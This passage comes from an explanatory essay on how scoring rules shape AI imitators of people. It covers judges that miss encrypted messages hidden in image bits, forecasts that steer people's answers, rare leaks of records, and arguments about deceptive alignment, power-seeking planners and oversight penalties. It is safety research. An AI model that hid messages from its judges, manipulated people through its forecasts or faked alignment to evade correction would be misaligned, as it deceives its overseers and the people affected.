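Taylor and colleagues give the example of a judge that can assess grammar but not content. Training against it would produce grammatical answers, whether or not they were correct. Even a very capable judge can miss some differences. In the example of messages hidden in cat pictures, the imitator could put the message in the lowest-order bits of the image, which would be random in an ordinary picture. If it encrypted the message with the recipient's public key, a judge without the private key couldn't feasibly tell it from noise. A predictor's log loss would rise even if no judge could detect the message,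 because reserving probability for pictures containing messages would leave too little for the person's real pictures.

A judge can also fail to detect a lack of variety. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, a 2017 paper on adversarial training, proves that a judge of limited size can't reliably distinguish the true distribution from one that only repeats a finite list of examples. The required length of the list is roughly proportional to the judge's number of parameters. An imitator could therefore pass by memorising enough answers.

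A richer judge misses fewer differences between distributions. According to *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017), a judge can tell any two distributions apart if combinations of its features can approximate every bounded continuous function. But the paper's guarantee that results will carry over from the training examples requires the set of possible judges to be small enough, and a richer set generally needs more data.

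Judges can also put too much weight on one feature. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post by Christiano, describes a video game in which a human player sometimes collects a star and the machine can't learn to do so. The judge may learn the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. Training then pushes the machine to try for stars, and it may end up with very few points, even if it could score as many as the player. Christiano's solution, an application of his idea of meeting halfway, is for the player to inspect the rule and stop collecting stars so that the judge learns a different one.

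### Do the objections to the log score still hold?

Arbital uses Sudoku to illustrate the objection that the log score is hard to interpret in absolute terms. Suppose people always solve a certain type of Sudoku puzzle and the imitator can't. A judge that knows people always solve these puzzles can check the imitator's grid and see that the imitation is poor, but it's hard to tell this from the log score alone.

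For the Sudoku grid, the designer can work out what that number means. If there is only one solution and people always find it, the lowest possible loss is zero. This is harder for the comments somebody writes while solving the puzzle, because nobody knows how predictable they are. Today's language models compute exact probabilities, so the designer can calculate the loss exactly, but this objection still holds because the lowest possible loss remains unknown.

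Some checks can show a designer that something is wrong with a model even when the lowest possible loss is unknown. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) describes one from 2019, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next token as it continues its own text. For a perfect model, the average uncertainty should stay stable as the text gets longer. In practice it grows, even for models with a low loss on real text.

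The other objection was that some behaviour is hard to assign probabilities to, which was a serious obstacle in 2016. Taylor and colleagues considered variational autoencoders, a type of generative model, promising for imitation, but noted that these models could imitate people efficiently only with a restricted class of reversible algorithms. A language model avoids this problem because the probability of an answer can be calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Some commercial services hide these probabilities from users, as *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out, but the developer who trains the model has them.

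The probabilities a model computes can be inaccurate. In the earlier example of the two secret primes, a language model can compute the probability it gives to any number, but it can't easily recognise which numbers are likely.

The model could imitate the person by choosing two primes in its hidden reasoning and then writing their product. The probability of the final answer would then be a sum over every piece of reasoning that could have led to it, which nobody can compute exactly. Probabilities are therefore hard to compute again for models that reason before they answer.

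Frongillo and colleagues prove that when exact probabilities aren't available, a designer can score the squared distance between two distributions using two draws from the model, but that no fixed number of draws is enough for the log score. A scheme that draws a random number of samples, however, can give the right log score on average.

### Fine-tuning on features

Jelassi and colleagues train language models to match features of real text. In their method, *energy-based fine-tuning*, the model reads the start of a text and writes several continuations. A frozen copy of the original model converts each continuation into a list of features, using its activations at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth. The loss is the squared distance between the average features of the model's continuations and the features of the real continuation.

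In expectation, this loss is the squared distance between the model's average features and the true average, plus the variance of the real text's features. The model can't change the variance, so the loss is proper. But the variance is unknown, so this score also doesn't show how good the model is in absolute terms.

Training rewards each continuation for being similar to the real one and penalises it for being similar to the model's other continuations. Without the penalty, the model would not score better by varying its answers. Jelassi and colleagues describe an optional version that shrinks the penalty to favour fidelity over diversity. In the yes/no example, with one feature for each answer, the full penalty makes 70% yes the best forecast. Halving the penalty raises the best forecast to 90%, so the optional version is a poor choice for training an imitator.

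The loss is strictly proper only if different distributions always have different average features. Jelassi and colleagues hypothesise that their features nearly meet this condition. They can't meet it fully, because training used eight-token continuations, and there are vastly more possible eight-token texts than features. However, the full objective also includes an optional log score with its own weight, much like Taylor's third method. If that weight is positive, the combination is strictly proper whatever the features are.

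In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 100,000 programming questions with solutions. They compared feature matching with training on the log score and with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for writing programs that passed tests. The table shows the best results for each method. To measure the share of problems solved, they had each model always pick the most likely token.

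| Training | Problems solved | Log loss | Feature loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| Log score | 48.3% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Feature matching | 54.8% | 0.207 | 0.258 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.5% | 0.774 | 0.442 |

Reinforcement learning improved the programs but made the model much worse at predicting real solutions. Feature matching improved both, and reached a lower log loss than training on the log score. Jelassi and colleagues think this is because their features, once rescaled so that a few don't dominate, make the loss approximate a log score for whole sequences when the model is already close to the real distribution. On raw code without questions, however, the two methods had almost the same log loss, at 0.499 and 0.501. Feature matching is also slower per update because the model has to generate text during training.

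The choice of features seems to have mattered less than the rescaling. Replacing the frozen model with a randomly weighted one hurt the results only modestly, and using a larger trained model made little difference, while removing the rescaling hurt much more. These experiments support the general approach of feature matching, but provide little evidence for or against Taylor's suggestion that designers could save effort by choosing the features they care about. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and the training texts were code and translations, not records of one person's behaviour.

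### Scoring what a text says

A designer can choose features more directly by scoring the points that a text makes. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to peer grading and treats the instructor's reviews as the truth. A language model summarises the instructor's reviews of an assignment into points, such as whether the algorithm's logic is correct. For each point, the model then records whether a student's review agrees, disagrees or doesn't mention it. Not mentioning a point counts as forecasting its usual frequency, so if the logic is correct in 70% of submissions, a review that doesn't mention the logic counts as giving a 70% chance that it is correct.

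Each point has its own proper score, and the total is their sum. Many such sums are proper, so Lu and colleagues choose the one with the smallest squared difference from the marks that instructors gave the reviews, while requiring every part to stay proper. In the resulting *Aligned Scoring Rule*, how much each point counts depends on the instructors' judgements.

They tested it on 516 reviews from 22 assignments in two algorithms courses, with marks out of 10:

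| Score | Squared error | Correlation with instructor's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned Scoring Rule | 1.73 | 0.72 |
| Same mark for every review | 3.74 | none |
| Earlier rule, not fitted to marks | 9.54 | 0.29 |

In one assignment examined closely, the learned rule gave considerable weight to points about correctness and very little to points about clarity. The rule is guaranteed to be proper if the language model doesn't reverse the reviews' opinions more than half the time, and if students either know the answer on a point or know only how often it usually occurs.

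The rule suits its purpose, but it would be a bad objective for training an imitator of the instructor. It treats a single review as a forecast, while an imitator's reviews should vary as the instructor's do. Suppose the instructor approves of the logic in 70% of submissions and always comments on it, but the imitator can't tell good logic from bad. Saying nothing about the logic scores at least as well as any opinion, so training would favour reviews that omit it. The imitator would learn to avoid whatever it found hard to predict, even if the instructor always comments on it.

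Other text scores can rise when nothing relevant has improved. Xu and colleagues tested this by altering reviews, summaries and answers without adding useful information, such as by appending filler sentences, rephrasing the text or stating its opinions more strongly. When a language model graded each text against a reference, its scores agreed with human ratings better than the other methods' scores did. But the alterations significantly raised these scores in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, depending on the language model.

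Xu and colleagues propose a score based on *mutual information*, a measure of how much one text reveals about another. Changing a text without adding information about the reference can't increase the true mutual information between them, although a score can only estimate it. They split the reference into individual statements and use a language model to check whether the text supports each one. They do the same with a reference from an unrelated task and subtract the result, so generic remarks that would fit either reference tend to cancel out.

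None of the 30 tests significantly raised this score. The score used Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed 20 of the tests when it graded the texts directly, so the improvement came from the design rather than a better model. However, the score agreed less well with human ratings, with a correlation of 0.21 on summaries, compared with 0.40 to 0.48 for direct grading. Xu and colleagues also used a fixed set of alterations and did not train a model against the score, so training could find ways of raising it that they didn't try.

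## When does a good score fail to make an imitator honest or safe?

The proofs about proper rules assume that the person behaves the same way whatever the predictor states. If she sees the forecast before she answers, it may change her answer. Researchers call a forecast *performative* if it changes the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the example of automated credit scoring, where customers can change their finances to game the model until it no longer works.

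Suppose the person's software shows her the stated probability of yes, *q*, next to each request. She tends to go along with it, and says yes with probability 0.4 + 0.4*q*. Only *q* = 2/3 is *self-consistent*, meaning that it is still correct after she has seen it. But other forecasts have a lower expected loss:

| Stated probability of yes | True probability | Brier (short form) | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
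| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.637 |
| 0.815 | 0.726 | 0.207 | 0.611 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.200 | infinite |

The best forecast under the Brier score is a 100% chance that she will say yes, which is wrong by 20 percentage points. The best forecast under the log score is 81.5%, which is wrong by 9 points.

The Brier score rewards this exaggeration because the predictor can now affect *p*(1 − *p*), the part of the expected loss that comes from her own variability. Stating 1 adds a squared error of 0.04 but makes her more predictable, which lowers *p*(1 − *p*) from 0.222 to 0.160.

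Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where the forecast influences the outcome, exactly one forecast is self-consistent, and a different forecast scores better. If the forecast's influence follows a smooth curve chosen at random, then under mild conditions a best-scoring forecast that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is almost never self-consistent.

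There is also a limit on how wrong the best-scoring forecast can be. For two outcomes and the Brier score, its error is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the example, this limit is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which equals the actual error. In simulations with five outcomes and random influences, the typical error was smaller than the limit but still substantial.

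With two outcomes, a proper rule can be designed to make the error as small as desired. In the example, a rule with an exponential curve can reduce the error to 1 percentage point, with a forecast of 68.3% and a true probability of 67.3%. But that rule penalises a small error near 90% about nine million times as heavily as the same error near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that guarantees such a small error is similarly uneven, and that with three or more outcomes no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

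Sometimes several forecasts are self-consistent. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. But the forecast with the best Brier score is 100%, and a run then happens with a probability of 94.6%. This forecast scores best because a near-certain run is easier to predict, not because the AI has a stake in the bank's failure.

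### Which training methods reward this?

Most imitators learn from a fixed record of a person's answers. The person gave those answers before the model made any forecasts, so no forecast can change them, and the model can lower its loss only by predicting them better.

The developer might later show her the forecasts, record her new answers and train the model again. If the first forecast is 50%, she says yes 60% of the time. Retraining raises the forecast to 60%, and she then says yes 64% of the time. The next round raises her rate to 65.6%, and later rounds bring it closer to 66.7%. Each round fits the forecast to answers that are already fixed, so the process settles on the self-consistent forecast instead of climbing to 100%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove similar results for repeated gradient descent and for prediction markets with many small traders. Where several forecasts are self-consistent,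 the starting forecast determines which one the process reaches. In the bank example, retraining from 50% leads to 10%, and retraining from 70% leads to 90%.

Developers create an incentive to manipulate when they choose between models by scoring forecasts that people saw before acting. Suppose a company tests 20 predictors on live requests and keeps the one with the lowest Brier loss. If one of them always shows "100% yes" and this leads people to say yes, it wins. Reinforcement learning on live outcomes, with the score as the reward, creates the same incentive.

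*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other ways the problem can arise unintentionally. A model might search over possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or it might learn from historical data alone and then generalise badly when its forecasts start to have effects. A low loss on the historical data can't rule this out, because the forecasts had no effects there.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction into a design rule. Nothing that happens after a model's release may influence that model's training, which includes choosing between its saved versions. Developers may add later events to a future model's training data, as in the retraining example. If several forecasts would be self-consistent, separate code picks one by criteria that people can inspect.

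### Hiding the forecast

The simplest remedy is to score the predictor only on requests where the person didn't see its forecast. Suppose she says yes 60% of the time without a forecast, and 64% of the time after seeing a forecast of 60%. The best forecast is then 60%, and the predictor can't improve its score by trying to influence her. However, the forecast becomes inaccurate once she reads it.

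Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proposes a class of rules for yes/no forecasts that uses audits to discourage manipulation. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests that the predictor should report a set of self-consistent estimates, so that it can't choose among them.

Another approach is to score the excess loss instead of the loss. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, estimate it from several answers given under the same forecast. If a share *s* of *n* answers are yeses, the estimate for the Brier score is

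(*s* − *q*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1).

On average this equals the squared error of the forecast, so making the person more predictable no longer helps. In the example, the expected score is 0.04 for stating 100% and 0 for stating 2/3. The method needs at least two answers to comparable requests.

### Forecasts that depend on what someone does next

A forecast often affects the outcome by changing somebody's decision. Suppose a manager can word a request in two ways. The person being asked says yes to wording A 50% of the time and to wording B 25% of the time, and the manager uses whichever has the higher forecast. If the predictor gives a separate forecast for each wording, and the forecasts affect that person's answer only through the manager's choice, then 50% and 25% are correct whichever wording the manager uses. Boeken and colleagues prove that conditioning on the decision in this way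 guarantees that a correct forecast exists.

But the predictor can still gain by misleading the manager. If it reports honestly, the manager uses A and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it says 20% for A and 25% for B, the manager uses B and the expected loss falls to 0.19. Because A isn't used, nobody finds out that its forecast was wrong. The numbers come from a 2010 example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. They proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when there is a single predictor and the manager always picks the best-looking option.

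Hudson's solution uses two predictors and scores each by the other's loss minus its own. For each wording, the manager believes the more favourable forecast. If one predictor says 20% for A and the other says 50%, the manager uses A. Their expected losses are 0.34 and 0.25, so the honest predictor, which said 50%, gains 0.09 and the other loses 0.09. A predictor gains nothing by steering the manager towards an easier question, because that lowers both losses equally.

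Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the manager picks the best option and both forecasts for that option are correct. No other kind of rule that treats outcomes alike can achieve this. The proof assumes that the predictors know the true probabilities.

Hudson also tested the method on small networks, with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. By design, the training accounted for how forecasts changed the decision. With the ordinary log score, accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, while the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, accuracy and results both kept rising. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a network had already learned.

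*Decision scoring rules* reward the predictor according to how good the outcome is for the decision-maker. If the predictor gets 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, its expected reward is higher when the manager uses A. This reward alone doesn't encourage accuracy, since a forecast of 60% for A leads to the same choice as 50%. Boeken and colleagues add a strictly proper score that is too small to outweigh the difference in value between the options. The method requires the designer to specify how valuable each outcome is. It also gives the predictor a stake in the person's answer, which seems a bad property for a model meant to imitate her.

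### The cost of a rare, grave act

Even when forecasts have no influence, an imitator with a very good score can still do something disastrous. Suppose the person would never send a customer's records to a stranger, and an imitator does so with probability ε. If its other probabilities are in the right proportions to one another, its excess log loss is −ln(1 − ε), which is about ε nats when ε is small.

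A one-in-a-million chance of leaking records on each request lowers an imitator's expected log score by only a millionth of a nat, but at a million requests a day the imitator would leak records about once a day. Stating a 70.1% chance of yes instead of 70% lowers the expected score by more than twice as much, although nobody would notice the difference.

Giving leaks a larger outcome weight can't help, because the weight multiplies the loss only on examples where the person leaks something, and she never does. Even a weight of a billion wouldn't change the loss on any example in the record.

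A component weight does raise the loss, because it also penalises the predictor for expecting leaks that don't happen. Suppose the person always gives the same answer to a request, and the predictor puts probability ε on a leak instead. If the "leak" part of the full Brier score has a weight of W, the excess loss is (1 + W)ε². When ε is one in a million, W has to be about a million to match the log score. It is better to use the log score and add a second log score, with weight W, for whether she leaks the records. The excess loss is then about (1 + W)ε, so with a weight of 1,000, a one-in-a-million chance of a leak adds about a thousandth of a nat.

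Either way, the designer has to name the act in advance, and for written answers the computer can usually only estimate its total probability.

Under the log score, an imitator whose excess loss over a whole task is *d* nats has a probability of at most *d* of doing anything the person would never do. An excess of 0.001 nats, for example, means this happens in at most one task in 1,000. But designers rarely know the excess loss, and the guarantee covers only tasks like those used to measure it. If an imitator leaks records only in a situation missing from the data, the leak adds nothing to its measured excess loss.

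### Would a very good imitator be safe?

Cohen and Hutter consider it very unlikely that an advanced imitator would take over and let humanity die out, because training pushes it towards being indistinguishable from a person. They note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did, so an imitator that did this would be an extremely poor imitation of anyone.

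The log score supports this argument when the bad behaviour would be common in ordinary tasks. An imitator that tried to gain power in one task out of ten would have an excess loss of about 0.1 nats per task, which training could easily reduce. The support is much weaker for behaviour that is very rare or appears only in new situations. Nobody has ever been in a position to take over the world, so there is no record of what people would do in that position. The imitator's behaviour would depend on how it generalised from more ordinary cases.

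Most of the arguments that Cohen and Hutter rebut describe a part of the model that pursues its own goals. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a good predictor has to decide what to think about, so some part of it might treat accuracy as a goal and try to seize resources to achieve it. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would need to understand only the computation it runs in. Its choices have no visible effect on the outside world before the prediction is finished, so a theory about such effects would add complexity without explaining anything. This reply fits training on a fixed record well, but it would be weaker if developers selected models by their results after release.

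Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a model that can simulate human planning must contain a planner, which might make plans of its own. Cohen and Hutter answer that the planner produces plans only as part of predicting a person, and that nothing carries out any other plan. An imitator carries out some of the actions it predicts, but the score favours actions the person would choose.

Gwern Branwen's 2022 story raises the possibility that a model will treat its own text as the origin story of a dangerous AI and continue it. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human author could describe a takeover but couldn't write instructions that would work. That is a good reason to expect an imitator's takeover attempt to fail, but an imitator with real tools could still do some harm by acting out the story.

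Two other arguments involve a model that predicts perfectly until it has a chance to do damage. Christiano suggested in 2016 that a predictor might give significant weight to the hypothesis that distant intelligent beings are producing its data and will insert a harmful "mistake" at a well-chosen moment. Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would have to pick our world from some distribution over worlds, and that a simpler hypothesis is that the data came directly from that distribution.

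The other argument adapts a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and co-authors on *deceptive alignment*, in which a planner inside the model understands that it is in training, imitates people well to avoid being changed, and pursues its own goals after release. Cohen and Hutter doubt that training would teach a planner to care about anything after the current prediction. They add that the planner's only useful job during training would be the trivial one of approving the output of the part that does the imitating, so gradient descent should put its parameters to better use. They admit that this reply is not conclusive.

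In both cases, the honest model and the dangerous one have the same loss on every example before the harmful act, so the disagreement is about which one training is more likely to produce.

### Human drives and a bound on bad luck

Bengio and colleagues are more worried about imitation, although Cohen is also a co-author of their paper. They think training a model to imitate human writing plausibly gives it human drives, such as self-preservation, which could be dangerous in a system with superhuman abilities. A proper score doesn't remove such drives, because the best forecast of a person who would resist being replaced includes that resistance.

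One proposed alternative is a predictor that estimates whether statements are true instead of continuing text as a person would. Its training data present most sentences as "this author wrote X", and the model has to assess X as one possible explanation of why the author wrote it. The model then treats a person's goals as facts to explain rather than behaviour to copy.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical bound that covers models the score can't separate. They group all possible predictors into bands with similar losses. If *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply this share, then the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. For example, if at most one in a billion predictors in any band is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability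 is at most one in a million.

Those numbers are invented, and the paper doesn't measure *C* or *R* for a real network. It argues that *C* is small because training never rewards the effects of forecasts, and that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. The bound is therefore of little use for judging harm from a single act, such as one leaked file. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

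### Copying someone who plans

Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a flexible model that imitates people well will probably learn to plan, because people's decisions come partly from planning. But it is unlikely to learn exactly the same planning process. For example, a person might look only a few months ahead, while the model learns to plan with no time limit. Such a model might seek power, because power is useful for almost any long-term goal.

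Cohen and Hutter reply that humans have never planned this way, even when they try very hard, so the data are evidence against the hypothesis. They add that predicting human behaviour in most situations and perfect planning in a few would require a strangely complicated theory.

How strongly the data count against the unlimited planner depends on how often the two kinds of planner differ. Suppose they differ on one recorded decision in 1,000, where the person's choice is nearly certain but the unlimited planner gives it a probability of only 1%. The average excess loss is then 0.0046 nats per decision, or 460 nats over 100,000 decisions, which is enough for an ideal statistical learner to rule out the unlimited planner. A real network with many larger errors left to fix might take a long time to correct this one. It could become good at planning before it learned the limits of human planning,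 so stopping training early might be risky. If the two planners never differ in the record, more training on that record won't help.

Krueger is unsure how serious the problem is. He notes that small mistakes in imitating people may be fairly harmless and that developers could choose types of model less likely to learn to plan.

### Predicting other AI systems

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider what happens when a predictor is accurate but predicts the wrong thing. They compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the process that collects text from the internet. The model must infer what kind of world and author would have produced the text so far. If it infers that the author is probably another AI system, it predicts what that system would write.

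They compare this to a human doing their best to mimic a malicious superintelligence. Nobody should trust that person, even though the person isn't a malicious superintelligence. A proper score makes the problem worse in one respect, because it rewards better prediction, and a better predictor copies the malicious system more faithfully.

Even a record of one person's behaviour may include text by other authors. If a chatbot drafted a fifth of the replies the person sent, the best forecast imitates the chatbot a fifth of the time. The designer would have to remove those replies, or label them so that the imitator can condition on the person having written the text herself.

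Hubinger and colleagues recommend this kind of careful conditioning more generally. Despite the risks, they consider it the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of large language models. They assume a predictor that makes each forecast as accurate as possible and doesn't use early forecasts to make later ones easier. Training on a fixed record encourages this, because the person's real words come next regardless of what the model predicted.

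### Asking the person when models disagree

If an imitator hasn't seen enough data to rule out that the person it imitates leaks records, it will occasionally leak them. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, avoid this by having the imitator ask that person for help when plausible models of her make different predictions.

The imitator keeps many models of the person and updates the probability of each one as she acts. Before each action, it ranks the models from most to least probable. It takes a model seriously if that model's probability is at least a small fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. For each possible action, the imitator then uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and it uses the remaining probability to ask the person to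 choose. For example:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say yes | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Say no | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Leak records | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask her | – | – | – | 10% |

If the imitator averaged the three models equally, it would leak records 1.7% of the time. When it uses the minimum of their probabilities, a single plausible model that rules out an action stops the imitator from taking that action on its own.

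If the imitator's set of plausible models includes the correct model of the person, the minimum probability those models give any action is at most her own probability of taking it. When the imitator asks her to choose, she does so with her own probabilities. So if it asks with probability θ, the total probability of each action is at most (1 + θ) times hers, which is zero for any action she would never take.

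Cohen and colleagues also prove a bound for whole histories. If an event would have been unlikely with the person acting the whole time, the bound limits its probability when the imitator acts, even though the imitator starts knowing nothing about her. This holds with high probability if α is small enough, and the chance that the imitator asks her falls towards zero over time. The environment never has to restart, which matters because some mistakes are irreversible. Like the guarantee for behaviour cloning, the bound assumes that one of the models is exactly right.

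In a simulation that illustrates the method, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator has about half a million models of how she picks four features of a restaurant, such as whether it has a Michelin star. A client who always demands a star leaves after a single recommendation without one. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client ever left.

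This method still uses the log score, because a model's probability depends on its prior probability and its total log loss on the person's actions. The protection comes from how the imitator uses those probabilities. The method needs a person who is available to answer, and tracking every plausible model takes far too much computation for a large network.

The difference between a person and a predictor of her also matters when developers use an imitator to restrain a more capable system. A common method is to train a language model by reinforcement learning while penalising its Kullback-Leibler divergence from an imitator. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show that this is not a reliable way to control an advanced system when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person. Suppose the person would never commit a certain harmful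 act, but the predictor can't rule it out and gives it a probability of one in a million. A system that always commits the act incurs a penalty of ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats, which a large reward could outweigh. The penalty would be infinite if it used the person's true probability of zero.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Their system builds on the imitator that asks for help, so it avoids anything that a plausible model of the person rules out. Computing this exactly is intractable so far, so any practical version would have to approximate it.
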